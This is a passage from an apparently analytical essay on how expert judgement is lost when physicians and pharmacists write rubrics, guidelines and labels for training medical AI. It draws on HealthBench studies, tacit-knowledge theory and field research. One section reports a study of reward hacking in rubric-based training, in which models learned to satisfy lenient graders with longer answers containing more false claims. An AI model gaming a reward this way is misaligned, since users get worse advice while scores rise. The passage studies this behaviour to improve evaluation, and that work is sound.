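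Missing information seems to cause some of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but in only 13.2% when OpenAI's physicians had found no uncertainty in it. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases when the uncertainty was purely medical and more information wouldn't have resolved it, so they could apparently agree that an answer should admit uncertainty. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and no physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the rest came from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

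These figures cover only the consensus criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade the medical summaries that Google shows above its search results, and 85% of the criteria it applied were specific to one conversation. Physicians might agree more on these specific criteria because they tend to be more concrete, but the published grades aren't enough to confirm it.

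HealthBench's automatic grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. OpenAI reported a score of 0.709 on a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, and *Does the Citation Matter?* reported 0.707 from a repeat of the test on a sample. A language model can therefore do the grading with little loss, at least on these criteria.

OpenAI also asked physicians to write the best answers they could. Physicians who worked alone scored below the models. Those given answers from OpenAI's 2024 models to start from improved on them, but those given answers from its April 2025 models did not, on average. This suggests that physicians can improve model answers less than they once could, at least as HealthBench measures it.

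Scoring answers against a list of criteria may put physicians at a disadvantage. The clinicians who answered *WHBench*'s questions wrote 94 words on average, while models typically write 200 to 500. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. A physician's correction of a mistake raises the score only if a criterion covers that mistake.

### Errors that no criterion covers

If answer B recommended ten times the safe dose of paracetamol, it would still score 70% on the pharmacist's rubric, because none of the six criteria mentions the dose. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often this happens. They had a language model answer questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, then had another model insert one error into each answer without seeing the rubric. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies.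 Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and a pharmacist, checked 117 of the altered HealthBench answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

On all three benchmarks, the original and altered answers most often got the same score. On HealthBench, which did best, the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. The original won most of the time for just three of the 13 kinds of error. Wrong doses were among the hardest errors to detect, although reviewers strongly agreed that they mattered. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored about the same as the safe version.

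Real chatbots may make these mistakes less often, or make different ones, and nobody had checked the original answers for errors. Ties were also the most common outcome with two other grading models, so the result doesn't depend much on the grader. The main cause of the ties was that the rubrics had no criterion about the changed fact. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the same gap, along with criteria so loosely worded that a wrong answer can meet them.

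Rubrics therefore preserve what an expert can anticipate, such as the facts a good answer needs and common mistakes, but not the expert's ability to spot a mistake nobody expected. A pharmacist who read the altered answer B would see the overdose immediately, even if they had not thought to write a criterion about it.

More specific criteria help, but only with the facts they cover. In a separate test on medical questions with known answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked particular facts. On the hardest cases, the share of ties between right and wrong answers rose from 3.6% to 39%. With a general criterion against invented evidence added, the grader caught 91% of invented studies but also flagged genuine ones, especially those published after its training data ended. Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim with a web search, which caught about 78% of a sample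 of errors that the rubrics had missed but flagged something in 55% of the original answers. A person with medical knowledge would still have to sort the real errors from the false alarms.

Scores also depend on how the rubric's author groups requirements. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, studied HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark with 1,135 physician-written criteria. Some of these give full points for meeting "at least one of" several requirements. If such a criterion is worth 8 points and lists four warnings, an answer with one warning gets all 8, but it would get 2 if each warning were a separate 2-point criterion. Splitting these criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points on the conversations that contained them. The ranking of six models stayed the same, so the problem matters more for absolute scores than for comparisons. Dixit and Hosseini accept that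 the physician may have wanted only one warning.

Five AI judges also looked for flaws in the rubrics. By majority vote, they found that the rubrics for 89% of conversations lacked a criterion that the user's request called for. This fits the results on inserted errors, but the judges agreed poorly on flaws in general, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the kind of flaw, so the 89% figure is only a rough guide.

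### Criteria written by models

Physicians' time is expensive, so developers increasingly have language models write rubrics. According to *RubricRAG* (2026), rubrics that models wrote without examples shared little wording with human-written ones for the same questions and matched them only moderately in meaning. That alone doesn't show that the models' rubrics are worse, because two physicians might also write quite different rubrics.

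*ClinAlign* (2026) trained a model with automatically drafted rubrics, and again with versions that physicians had revised. The physicians' versions improved results on six of seven measures, by 1.7 to 6.9 points, but worsened the seventh by 3.6 points. The researchers also generated rubrics from a set of general principles about health answers. Training with these on more questions gave better results than the physicians' rubrics on five of the seven measures. The physicians' revisions therefore improved training, but using cheaper rubrics on more questions more or less made up for not having them.

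A model also writes better rubrics if it can see a good answer first. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), training with these rubrics consistently produced better models than training with rubrics written without a reference answer. A pharmacist could therefore contribute by writing a reference answer, which may be quicker than listing everything that makes an answer good.

More recent methods try to do without experts. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had a model write several rubrics, pick the one that best separated good answers from bad, and then add and remove criteria. Scores from the resulting rubrics agreed with those from expert-written rubrics 9% better than the best alternative method's scores did. Training on these rubrics gave HealthBench results 4.5% better than training on the strongest rival method's rubrics. Both comparisons are with other model-written rubrics,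 so they show progress towards the experts' standard but not that the method has reached it.

### Training a model to meet the criteria

In rubric-based training, a model answers a question, a grader marks the answer against the rubric, and the score takes the place of the reward model's score in RLHF. When all the weights are positive, the reward is

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

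Training with expert-curated criteria can improve a model cheaply. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on instructions paired with such criteria, which raised the average score on separate test prompts from 0.756 to 0.795. The grading cost about $12. The gain is probably a little overstated, because the researchers used the same test prompts to choose the best of ten versions of the model.

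However, a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on medical and science questions, using rubrics from a collection that a language model had generated. They trained with both a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. As a check, three leading models then marked the answers against the same rubrics.

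With the weak grader, the reward kept rising but the checking models' scores soon levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the medical model had newly learned to satisfy. All three checking models rejected 39% of them early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. In the warfarin example, a lenient grader might accept a general remark about side effects as an explanation of the bleeding risk. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends a similar check during training, in which a stronger model from a different family grades every answer a second time.

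A better grader reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it when the rubric itself is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger grader. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. Their ratings of overall quality without the rubrics also fell after this training, though less than half as far as after training with the weak grader. The table shows how the ratings without the rubrics changed, on a scale from one to seven.

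| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The answers had become much longer and made more claims, including more false ones. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and 9% for being correct or leaving something out. A model can raise its score on such a rubric by mentioning everything that might be relevant. For a question about warfarin, it could list every painkiller, every side effect and every reason to see a doctor, and the user might miss the one sentence about ibuprofen.

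The heavy weight on content coincided with the decline in quality, but the researchers didn't change the weights to see whether quality recovered. The study also relied on AI judges, although their verdicts on individual criteria matched those of human experts about as well as experts match one another in similar studies. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more penalties and updating the rubric as the model changes. Like other criteria, though, a penalty can only cover a mistake that someone has already thought of.

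Rubrics written by physicians may reduce the problem but don't remove it. About 76% of the weight in HealthBench rewards content, and 23% concerns errors or things to avoid. The model trained with the stronger grader kept improving on HealthBench until training ended, but again, judges who didn't see the rubrics preferred the original model's answers. A higher HealthBench score after rubric training, such as the one *Rubricon* reports, may therefore partly reflect longer answers. Physicians could test this by comparing answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric.

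## Organisational research on how expertise is stored and passed on

Since the 1940s, philosophers and organisational researchers have tried to explain why experts can do more than they can write down. For example, a pharmacist may spot an overdose that their own rubric doesn't mention. Almost none of these researchers studied people who label data for AI, so applying their findings to labelling is an inference.

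### Rules and skills

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. Someone can know every rule and maxim of chess and still play badly, and a child can learn to play by watching. Ryle rejected the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule. Picking a rule that fits the situation is itself something a person can do well or badly. If doing it well took another rule, picking that one would take a third, and so on without end. At some point the person must be able to choose well without consulting a rule.

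By the same reasoning, a guideline can't contain everything a labeller needs to apply it. A labeller given a rule against ibuprofen and similar painkillers must still decide whether it covers an answer about a menthol gel, and a further rule about gels would also need interpreting.

Some philosophers reject Ryle's distinction. In 2001 Stanley and Williamson argued that knowing how to ride a bicycle is a kind of factual knowledge, that of knowing that a particular way of riding works. But they added that the rider must grasp this fact in a practical way, which reading a sentence may not provide. So on either view, reading a guideline may not be enough to acquire a skill.

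The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, stays upright by steering into each wobble. For a given tilt, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

Polanyi's example of a police witness is closer to preference labelling. The witness can recognise a face among thousands but can't describe it. They can still put together a good likeness from pictures of noses, eyes and mouths, without knowing how they match the pictures to their memory. Similarly, an expert comparing two chatbot answers may be able to pick the better one for reasons they couldn't have put in a guideline.

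### Lasers, photocopiers and bread

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) provides evidence of how much tacit knowledge matters at work, which philosophers' examples don't. It studies how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure, after a Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. Success was easy to recognise, because a laser either works or it doesn't. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at five North American ones. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there, and many needed several visits.

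The scientists with working lasers often didn't know which features mattered. One told Collins that he had four theories of how the device worked, all contradicting each other. Collins later explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* that anyone working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

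Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be extremely precise. A British laboratory found the machining impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both were completely successful.

Not all the missing knowledge was tacit, however. A member of the original laboratory admitted that its articles always left out enough to stop others from building the laser. British universities saw each other as rivals, and some answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. The study therefore can't show how much of the gap came from secrecy.

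Collins (2001) later divided tacit knowledge into five kinds, which helps to separate these causes. The last column applies them to the warfarin question.

| Kind | Why the learner doesn't get it | Possible example in labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert holds it back or has no room for it | The guideline has to fit on two pages |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise that the learner needs to hear it | The pharmacist forgets that lay labellers may not recognise brand names for ibuprofen |
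| Ostensive | Words fail, but showing works | What a worrying bruise looks like |
| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without realising that it matters | The pharmacist always looks for the patient's age first |
| Uncognisable | Nobody knows how people do it, as with speaking fluently | Sensing that the writer of a smooth answer doesn't understand the subject |

A longer guideline could include concealed knowledge, and a photograph could convey ostensive knowledge. Labellers' questions might reveal what the pharmacist forgot to explain, and someone watching the pharmacist work might notice the habit of checking the age. Uncognisable knowledge would be the only kind that a patient guideline writer could not capture.

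The anthropologist Julian Orr found a similar gap among technicians who repaired photocopiers for Xerox. Company manuals gave them a series of tests to get from an error code to a repair, and this worked when a machine failed in a way its designers had predicted. When a machine failed in other ways, technicians swapped stories about earlier faults until they had an explanation that fitted. In 1991 Brown and Duguid used Orr's fieldwork to argue that the official description of a job can omit much of what makes it succeed, so managers who enforce it can make the work worse.

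Xerox later set up Eureka, a database of repair tips that technicians wrote and other technicians checked. The technicians could evidently write down much of what they knew, but their readers were also technicians, who knew what a healthy machine sounded like. Similarly, a tip written by one pharmacist for another might help a lay labeller much less than it would help a pharmacist.

Ikujiro Nonaka is more optimistic about turning skill into text. He describes a cycle in which people absorb a skill by working beside someone who has it (socialisation), express part of it in words or designs (externalisation), combine that with other written knowledge (combination), and practise the result until it becomes a skill again (internalisation). His best-known example is a bread-making machine from the Japanese company Matsushita. Early versions made poor bread, so a software developer trained with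 a hotel's head baker and noticed the baker's unusual way of stretching the dough. After about a year of trial and error, she and the engineers reproduced the movement by putting ribs inside the machine.

Nonaka's cases are mostly successes, so they don't show how often such attempts fail. The Matsushita engineers could also taste the bread after every change. If the comparison holds for labelling, someone who writes a guideline should watch pharmacists judge answers, then check whether lay labellers using the draft reach the same verdicts as the pharmacists. Asking pharmacists to list their criteria would skip the observation, from which the developer at Matsushita learned most.

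### The cost of moving knowledge

In 1994 Eric von Hippel defined the "stickiness" of information as the cost of moving it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. The same fact can therefore be stickier for one person than for another. A sentence about bleeding risk is enough for a nurse, but a lay labeller may need a short course first. Von Hippel argued that when information is sticky, people tend to solve the problem where the information already is. A developer following this approach would send drug questions to pharmacists and use guidelines for knowledge that is easier to move.

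Gabriel Szulanski (1996) studied 122 attempts, in eight companies, to copy a successful practice from one part of the company to another. The biggest obstacles in his data were that recipients lacked the background to absorb the practice, that nobody was sure why it worked, and that the two sides got on badly. These mattered more than a lack of motivation to share or learn, which was a common explanation for such failures. The findings rest on people's own reports of what went wrong, so they are limited evidence, but they suggest that paying lay labellers more to study a guideline would do little if they lack the background to understand it.

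Organisations can also lose knowledge they already have. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) examined US shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. They modelled a yard's knowledge as

knowledge this month = λ × knowledge last month + ships built

where λ is the share that survives from one month to the next. At λ = 0.75, in line with their estimates, only about 3% of a yard's knowledge would survive a year without production. Yards that opened later started out more productive, so they had apparently learned from the earlier ones, but after opening they didn't seem to learn from each other. Thompson reanalysed Liberty ship records in 2007 and found much slower forgetting, so the 3% is probably far too low.

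Stored labels don't fade in this way, though medical advances can make them wrong. The understanding of difficult cases that a team of labellers builds up is easier to lose. A developer who changes contractors may keep the guideline but not the team's shared sense of how to apply it.

### March's model of an organisation that learns from its members

An organisation can lose knowledge even when nobody leaves, because its members come to agree. March (1991) built a simple simulation of how this happens in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*.

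The simulated world consists of 30 facts, each either true or false. Each of 50 people starts with a random belief about each fact (true, false or no opinion). The organisation has a "code", which represents its rules, procedures and accepted wisdom. The code contains no beliefs about the facts at the start. Two kinds of learning then take place in every round.

- People learn from the code. Wherever the code holds a view that differs from a person's, the person adopts it with probability p1.
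- The code learns from the people whose beliefs are right about more facts than the code is. If most of this better-informed group disagree with the code about a fact, the code changes to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p2)^k, where k is the number in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who don't.

Suppose p2 is 0.5, and five of the better-informed group disagree with the code about ibuprofen while two agree. Then k is 3, and the code changes with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

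People in the model never check their beliefs against the world. Knowledge improves only by copying, and people copy the code's mistakes as readily as its true beliefs. Eventually everyone agrees with the code about everything, and learning stops even if the shared beliefs are wrong.

March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting. Organisations ended up knowing by far the most when the code learned quickly and people conformed slowly. If the code contains the false belief that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and six people know otherwise, the code can learn the right answer only while at least some of them still hold it. When p1 is 0.9, there is a 53% chance that all six will adopt the error in the first round. When p1 is 0.1, the chance is one in a million, and on average three or four of the six still know the right answer after five rounds.

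The drawback of slow conformity is that the organisation takes longer to reach its final state and the slow learners know less along the way. March found that a mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners produced most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit in the short term, so people have little reason to choose to learn slowly.

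New recruits can also supply disagreement. When people conformed quickly, replacing a moderate share of them each round improved the code. The newcomers knew less on average than those who left, but some were right where everybody else was wrong. Turnover mattered more when the world changed. When each fact had a 2% chance of reversing each round, an organisation with no turnover learned at first, but its beliefs gradually became no better than chance. An organisation that replaced 10% of its members each round kept a moderate level of knowledge. March notes that recruiting people who already agree with the code would remove much of this benefit.

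A labelling guideline resembles the code in March's model, though March didn't study labelling. The guideline shapes what labellers do, and developers may revise it after learning from them. If March's model applies here, a company that scores pharmacists by how well they follow the guideline will discourage the disagreements that could show where it is wrong. A developer could instead ask experts to mark each case where they think the guideline gives the wrong answer, and use those cases to revise it.

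Labelling differs from March's model in two important ways. First, a pharmacist can follow a bad rule at work without coming to believe it, so the knowledge missing from the labels is still there for the developer to ask about. Second, the organisational code in March's model automatically learns from people who are right more often, whereas a developer usually can't tell who those people are without gold labels or credentials. A developer who treats agreement with the guideline as skill would choose the most conformist labellers as teachers.

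### Expert systems

AI developers tried to extract expertise directly long before they trained chatbots. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes expert systems as programs that solve problems by applying substantial knowledge of a specific area. Knowledge engineers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, called this stage the bottleneck in building expert systems, because getting knowledge out of experts was slow and difficult.

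The method could work well within a narrow area. MYCIN, a Stanford program with several hundred rules, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists rated its recommendations for ten cases of meningitis. They judged MYCIN's treatments acceptable in 65% of their ratings, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. The written rules had evidently captured enough knowledge to match the experts on these cases.

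Teaching with the same rules was harder. When William Clancey used MYCIN's rules in a program for medical students, he found that they often lacked reasons. One rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Without knowing that the drug can stain developing teeth, a student couldn't tell when to break the rule, for instance if nothing else would save the child's life. Lay labellers would have the same difficulty with a guideline that gave verdicts without reasons.

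Expert systems also tended to fail abruptly outside the cases their engineers had prepared for, which the engineers called falling off the "knowledge cliff". Forsythe, an anthropologist who did long fieldwork among them, argues in *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* that the problem was only partly technical. When the engineers described their own jobs, they mentioned writing code and solving problems but left out much of their social and routine work. Their interviews with experts were selective too. For example, an expert who describes diagnosis as a chain of inferences may not mention phoning a colleague, and an engineer who thinks of work in the same way won't ask about it.

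Forsythe and Buchanan (1989), in *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, report that some of the problems came from interviewing technique and others from how engineers thought about knowledge, so better interviews could have helped, but perhaps not enough. Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, notes that any formal way of representing knowledge commits its users to assumptions about the world, which bias the conclusions a program can reach. A preference label also has a built-in assumption, since it can express only that one answer is better than another.

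### Five AI tools in a US hospital

Machine learning seemed to avoid the bottleneck of experts having to explain their diagnoses, because a program could learn to reproduce them from thousands of labelled scans. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) examines a major US hospital's trial of such programs.

The researchers spent 11 months of 2019 in the radiology department, sat in on 31 meetings where managers assessed AI tools, and did 22 interviews. Most of the 23 managers were also practising radiologists. Five tools went through a full evaluation while the researchers were there.

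| Tool | Developers' reported score | Labels behind that score | Standard used in the hospital's trial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists | Taken further |
| Outlines of brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91 | One of four experts, then checked by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist | Taken further |
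| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Agreed view of two senior chest radiologists | Taken further |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's judgement | Future unclear |
| Breast cancer on ultrasound | 0.88 | Laboratory results or a one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist's judgement | Future unclear |

Four of the tools have AUC scores. AUC is the probability that a tool rates a randomly chosen abnormal case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. The brain tumour score measures the overlap between the tool's outline and an expert's. The developers of both breast cancer tools reported that their tools outscored radiologists, by 0.11 for mammograms and about 0.05 for ultrasound.

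All five tools disappointed the managers when they tried them on the hospital's own cases. The brain tumour tool, for example, included part of a patient's scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. Lebovitz and colleagues don't report scores for these trials, so it isn't clear how far performance fell.

Looking for an explanation, the managers began to doubt the labels. When they examined one of their own expert outlines of a brain tumour, they disagreed about how to draw it, because several professional standards give different results. A radiologist assessing the bone age tool admitted having no idea how good the experts were.

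Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointing trials by distinguishing know-what from know-how. A label records know-what, the verdict on a scan. Radiologists deal with uncertainty through know-how, such as comparing earlier scans, ordering another kind of image, considering the patient's history and consulting colleagues. The ultrasound tool received only two cropped images. In the mammogram study, radiologists judged each scan without seeing earlier ones, so that humans and AI would have the same information, although ignoring earlier scans would count as malpractice in ordinary practice.

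This explanation fits the bone age and brain tumour tools best, because they learned from experts' opinions on matters where experts differ and no later test can settle the answer. It fits the breast cancer tools less well. According to the paper's abstract, the labels for all five tools came from qualified experts, but the mammogram tool's labels came from biopsies and many of the ultrasound tool's came from laboratory tests. For these two tools, the weaker standard was the one used in the hospital's trial, where a correct prediction of a biopsy result could count as an error because the radiologist had got the case wrong. One manager said that the mammogram tool and the radiologists had both been wrong in many cases.

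Moving the tools to a new hospital could also explain some of the results, since they might do worse there even if every label were correct. Nobody had tested the bone age tool outside the hospital that developed it, and the brain tumour tool was trained on cleaner images than doctors usually get. To isolate the effect of missing know-how, the researchers would have needed something like a test of radiologists given only the same information as the tools.

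Much of what Lebovitz and colleagues call know-how isn't tacit in Polanyi's sense. An earlier scan, for example, is a file that a developer can give to a model. The more useful point for preference labelling may be that experts judge better under their normal working conditions. A pharmacist at a counter would ask what else the customer takes before mentioning ibuprofen, but can't ask when labelling a finished conversation. The physicians who graded HealthBench answers disagreed about twice as often when the conversation lacked context.

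The managers still pursued three of the tools, mainly because of how they planned to use them. Their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that even a flawed tool might improve it, and the same uncertainty about standards made the bone age tool worth exploring. The chest tool would only move urgent cases up the queue, and radiologists would still read every scan, so a false alarm would do little harm provided the tool didn't miss urgent cases. Lebovitz and colleagues recommend that human experts keep the final decision where the underlying knowledge is very uncertain.

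### Is it tacit, or just expensive to write down?

The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that researchers use the word "tacit" too freely. In their view, people leave much of their knowledge unwritten only because writing it down would cost more than it's worth. A group may also know a manual so well that its members no longer open it, and an outsider who never sees the manual then mistakes their knowledge for a skill that can't be written down.

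The laser study gives this objection some support. By the time Collins published, a journal had printed an article on building one version of the laser, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. The length of the wire to the electrode was also easy to specify once people understood that it mattered. But when an American laboratory set out to follow the article, it first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct.

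*Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* describes Duguid's (2005) reply that a written message makes sense only to readers who have a "codebook", the knowledge needed to interpret it. An author can put some of the codebook into the message, but readers then need to understand that part too, which is much like Ryle's regress. In practice, authors rely on what their readers already know, so a text that is complete for pharmacists can be inadequate for everybody else.

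If the economists are right, a developer should decide what to put in a guideline by comparing the expert time each rule takes to write with the expert time it saves. Suppose a pharmacist needs an hour to write and test a rule about a drug interaction, and three minutes to judge one comparison. The pharmacist could have labelled 20 comparisons in that hour, so the rule is worth writing if it lets lay labellers judge 500 comparisons correctly, but not if the interaction comes up only five times. This calculation only works for knowledge that lay labellers can use once it's written down.

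### Labels that carry unstated judgement

An expert can label cases without writing a guideline. A pharmacist can prefer answer B without being able to give every reason, and a model trained on enough such choices may learn the pattern behind them. This is a strong objection to the claim that tacit knowledge can't be passed to a model. Lin and colleagues' experiment on business proposals is consistent with this objection: examples of experts' scores improved a model's predictions, while the experts' stated criteria mostly didn't. According to Rutgers University, leading AI companies now buy demonstrations of complex work in fields such as law and medicine, hoping to pass on expert knowledge and ability.

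The objection doesn't hold when lay labellers work from guidelines. Pharmacists who label answers themselves apply their judgement directly. If they write a guideline instead, they have to put that judgement into words, which lay labellers then have to interpret and apply. Anything the pharmacists leave out or the labellers can't interpret will be missing from the labels, however many lay labellers are hired, so the model can't learn it from them.

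Expert labels also have limits, because a model can learn an unstated judgement only if its training examples contain the features the expert responded to. If a pharmacist rejects an answer because patients at their own pharmacy often misunderstand that kind of advice, the answer's text may show little sign of that reason. The model could also learn to favour a feature that merely correlates with the pharmacist's choices, such as brevity.

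Writing down some facts is also much more efficient than teaching them through preference labels. Among 1,000 drugs there are 499,500 possible pairs, and knowing that one pair is dangerous may reveal little about another. A model would need a very large number of comparisons to learn these interactions, whereas a reference table can list them. Expert labels are more useful for judgements that recur across many questions, such as whether an answer sounds more certain than the evidence allows.

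A developer who has to use lay labellers could combine the two methods. The labellers would judge practice cases, see which answers a pharmacist chose, and discuss their mistakes with the pharmacist, much as laser builders learned by visiting a working laboratory. They might learn things that neither they nor the pharmacist could state. They would still need enough background to notice what the pharmacist responds to, so the developer should test them afterwards on new drug questions that the pharmacist has also judged.

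## Interviews, field studies and records of labelling work

Guidelines and rubrics set out how labelling should be done. Researchers have studied how it is done in practice by interviewing developers and sitting in on their meetings, and journalists have talked to labellers. Interviews can explain why knowledge was lost but can't measure how much. For example, a pharmacist may remember rushing a judgement but can't say how many of their labels would have changed with another ten minutes.

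### Experts as data collectors

For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building AI for low-resource settings, where experts such as farmers and radiologists supply much of the data. The developers mostly treated these experts as data collectors and gave them standardised, repeatable tasks. When the data was poor, the developers blamed the experts, calling them lazy, corrupt or non-compliant, and tried to improve the data by disciplining them.

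In an invented example, a pharmacist keeps leaving drug questions blank because the form doesn't list the patient's other medicines. A developer who sees only the blanks may take them for laziness and make an answer compulsory. The data then look better, but the pharmacist's guesses have replaced an expert judgement that the form gave too little information.

Some of the experts may really have been careless. The interviews show how developers explain poor data, but they don't establish whether those explanations are right. Developers with more money or closer contact with their experts may also behave differently. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan recommend letting experts help design the datasets and models, which would at least give the pharmacist a chance to change the form.

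Published research shows the same narrow use of experts. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 machine-learning papers that mentioned experts, non-experts or expert knowledge in their titles. They counted 84 instances in which experts supplied data or answered questions about their field, and 22 in which experts advised on the project or helped to design it. Only four instances involved experts helping to decide what a system should predict and how people should use it.

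### Who counts as an expert

The same review found that 51 of the 112 papers gave no explicit criteria for calling somebody an expert or a non-expert. Díaz and Smith could often infer a criterion from other details, but not for 29 papers. The "experts in biology" in one paper were three graduate students and an undergraduate. In an earlier version of the review, *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development* (2023), Díaz and Smith point out that papers on medical systems may not specify whether their experts are cardiologists or ophthalmologists.

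These gaps affect any attempt to measure expertise loss, because the size of the loss depends on which experts a researcher compares the labellers with. Snow and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers matched expert labels on simple language tasks, but according to Díaz and Smith, the study did not specify who had made the expert labels. This omission hardly matters for recognising a sad sentence, but it would matter a great deal if a developer reported that lay labellers matched "medical experts" on warfarin and the experts were first-year students.

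The review can't show how common the problem is across machine learning. Díaz and Smith searched only the titles of English-language papers, and they dropped search terms such as "gold standard" because those papers rarely discussed human experts. Papers with "expert" in the title are presumably more careful about the term than most, so the true share of papers that don't define it could be higher. Defining the term doesn't guarantee good labels either, as the hospital managers found when they examined labels from qualified radiologists.

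### When developers can't give orders

Developers in a large company may know who has the expertise they need and still not get it. In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran followed AI developers at a multinational fashion company for four years. The developers needed help from people such as store managers and finance managers, who worked in other departments and had no obligation to meet them.

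Narayanan and colleagues compare two projects by the same developers, who obtained the expertise they needed in only one of them. Three conditions favoured success: it was clear whose job the task was, the task was central to that job, and different experts did it in much the same way. These conditions made the right people easier to identify and meant that a few of them held most of the relevant knowledge.

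The same developers worked on both projects, so differences in interviewing skill can't easily explain the result. This adds to Forsythe and Buchanan's finding that poor interviewing was only part of the trouble with expert systems. But two projects are too few to show which condition mattered most, or whether something else about the projects did.

Checking for drug interactions probably meets all three conditions, since pharmacists do it routinely. Deciding how a chatbot should talk to someone in distress fails at least the last one, as the three psychiatrists showed.

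### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed record of how expert judgement is gradually lost during a project. In the summer of 2025, one of the researchers joined a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. She attended its daily meetings, read its Slack messages and spent about 71 hours observing. The team had three developers, and the experts were mostly consultants from the university's teaching centre.

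| What the team needed | What it first tried or considered | What it ended up using |
|---|---|---|
| Example conversations | Recordings of real consultations | About 130 typed conversations between 18 experts and a chatbot playing a lecturer |
| Enough conversations to train on | More conversations with experts | 1,000 synthetic conversations modelled on the experts' |
| Criteria for a good answer | A draft by the developers, based on online advice | The same draft after small edits by experts |
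| Ratings of the chatbot's answers | Experts applying the criteria | Developers and a language model applying them |

Each change had a sensible reason. Recording real consultations might have stopped lecturers from speaking freely, and the experts found rating whole conversations tedious. But together the changes reduced the experts' involvement. The team generated nearly eight synthetic conversations for every one in which an expert took part, and had no time to check the synthetic ones directly before training on them.

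The experts' own conversations were also an imperfect sample of their work. One expert could complete only two or three conversations at a sitting because the simulated lecturer kept raising similar problems. To stay engaged, the expert picked the more interesting ones. A chatbot trained on conversations chosen this way may have too few examples of the dull questions that lecturers ask every week.

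Pairs of experts revised the criteria in three 90-minute workshops. Several had trouble remembering that they were judging the criteria and not the chatbot. They also couldn't see how a change in wording would affect the language model's ratings, so they mostly made minor edits. One expert asked for a way to change a criterion and see how the scores changed.

The developers then took over the rating because they felt they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. They may have been right, but the study doesn't measure how closely their ratings matched the experts'. The developers also paid less attention to criteria on which nearly every answer scored perfectly, since these couldn't distinguish between models. This makes sense for choosing between models, but not for deciding whether a model is safe. For example, 99 answers in 100 might meet a criterion against recommending ibuprofen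 with warfarin, and that criterion might still be the most important one on the list.

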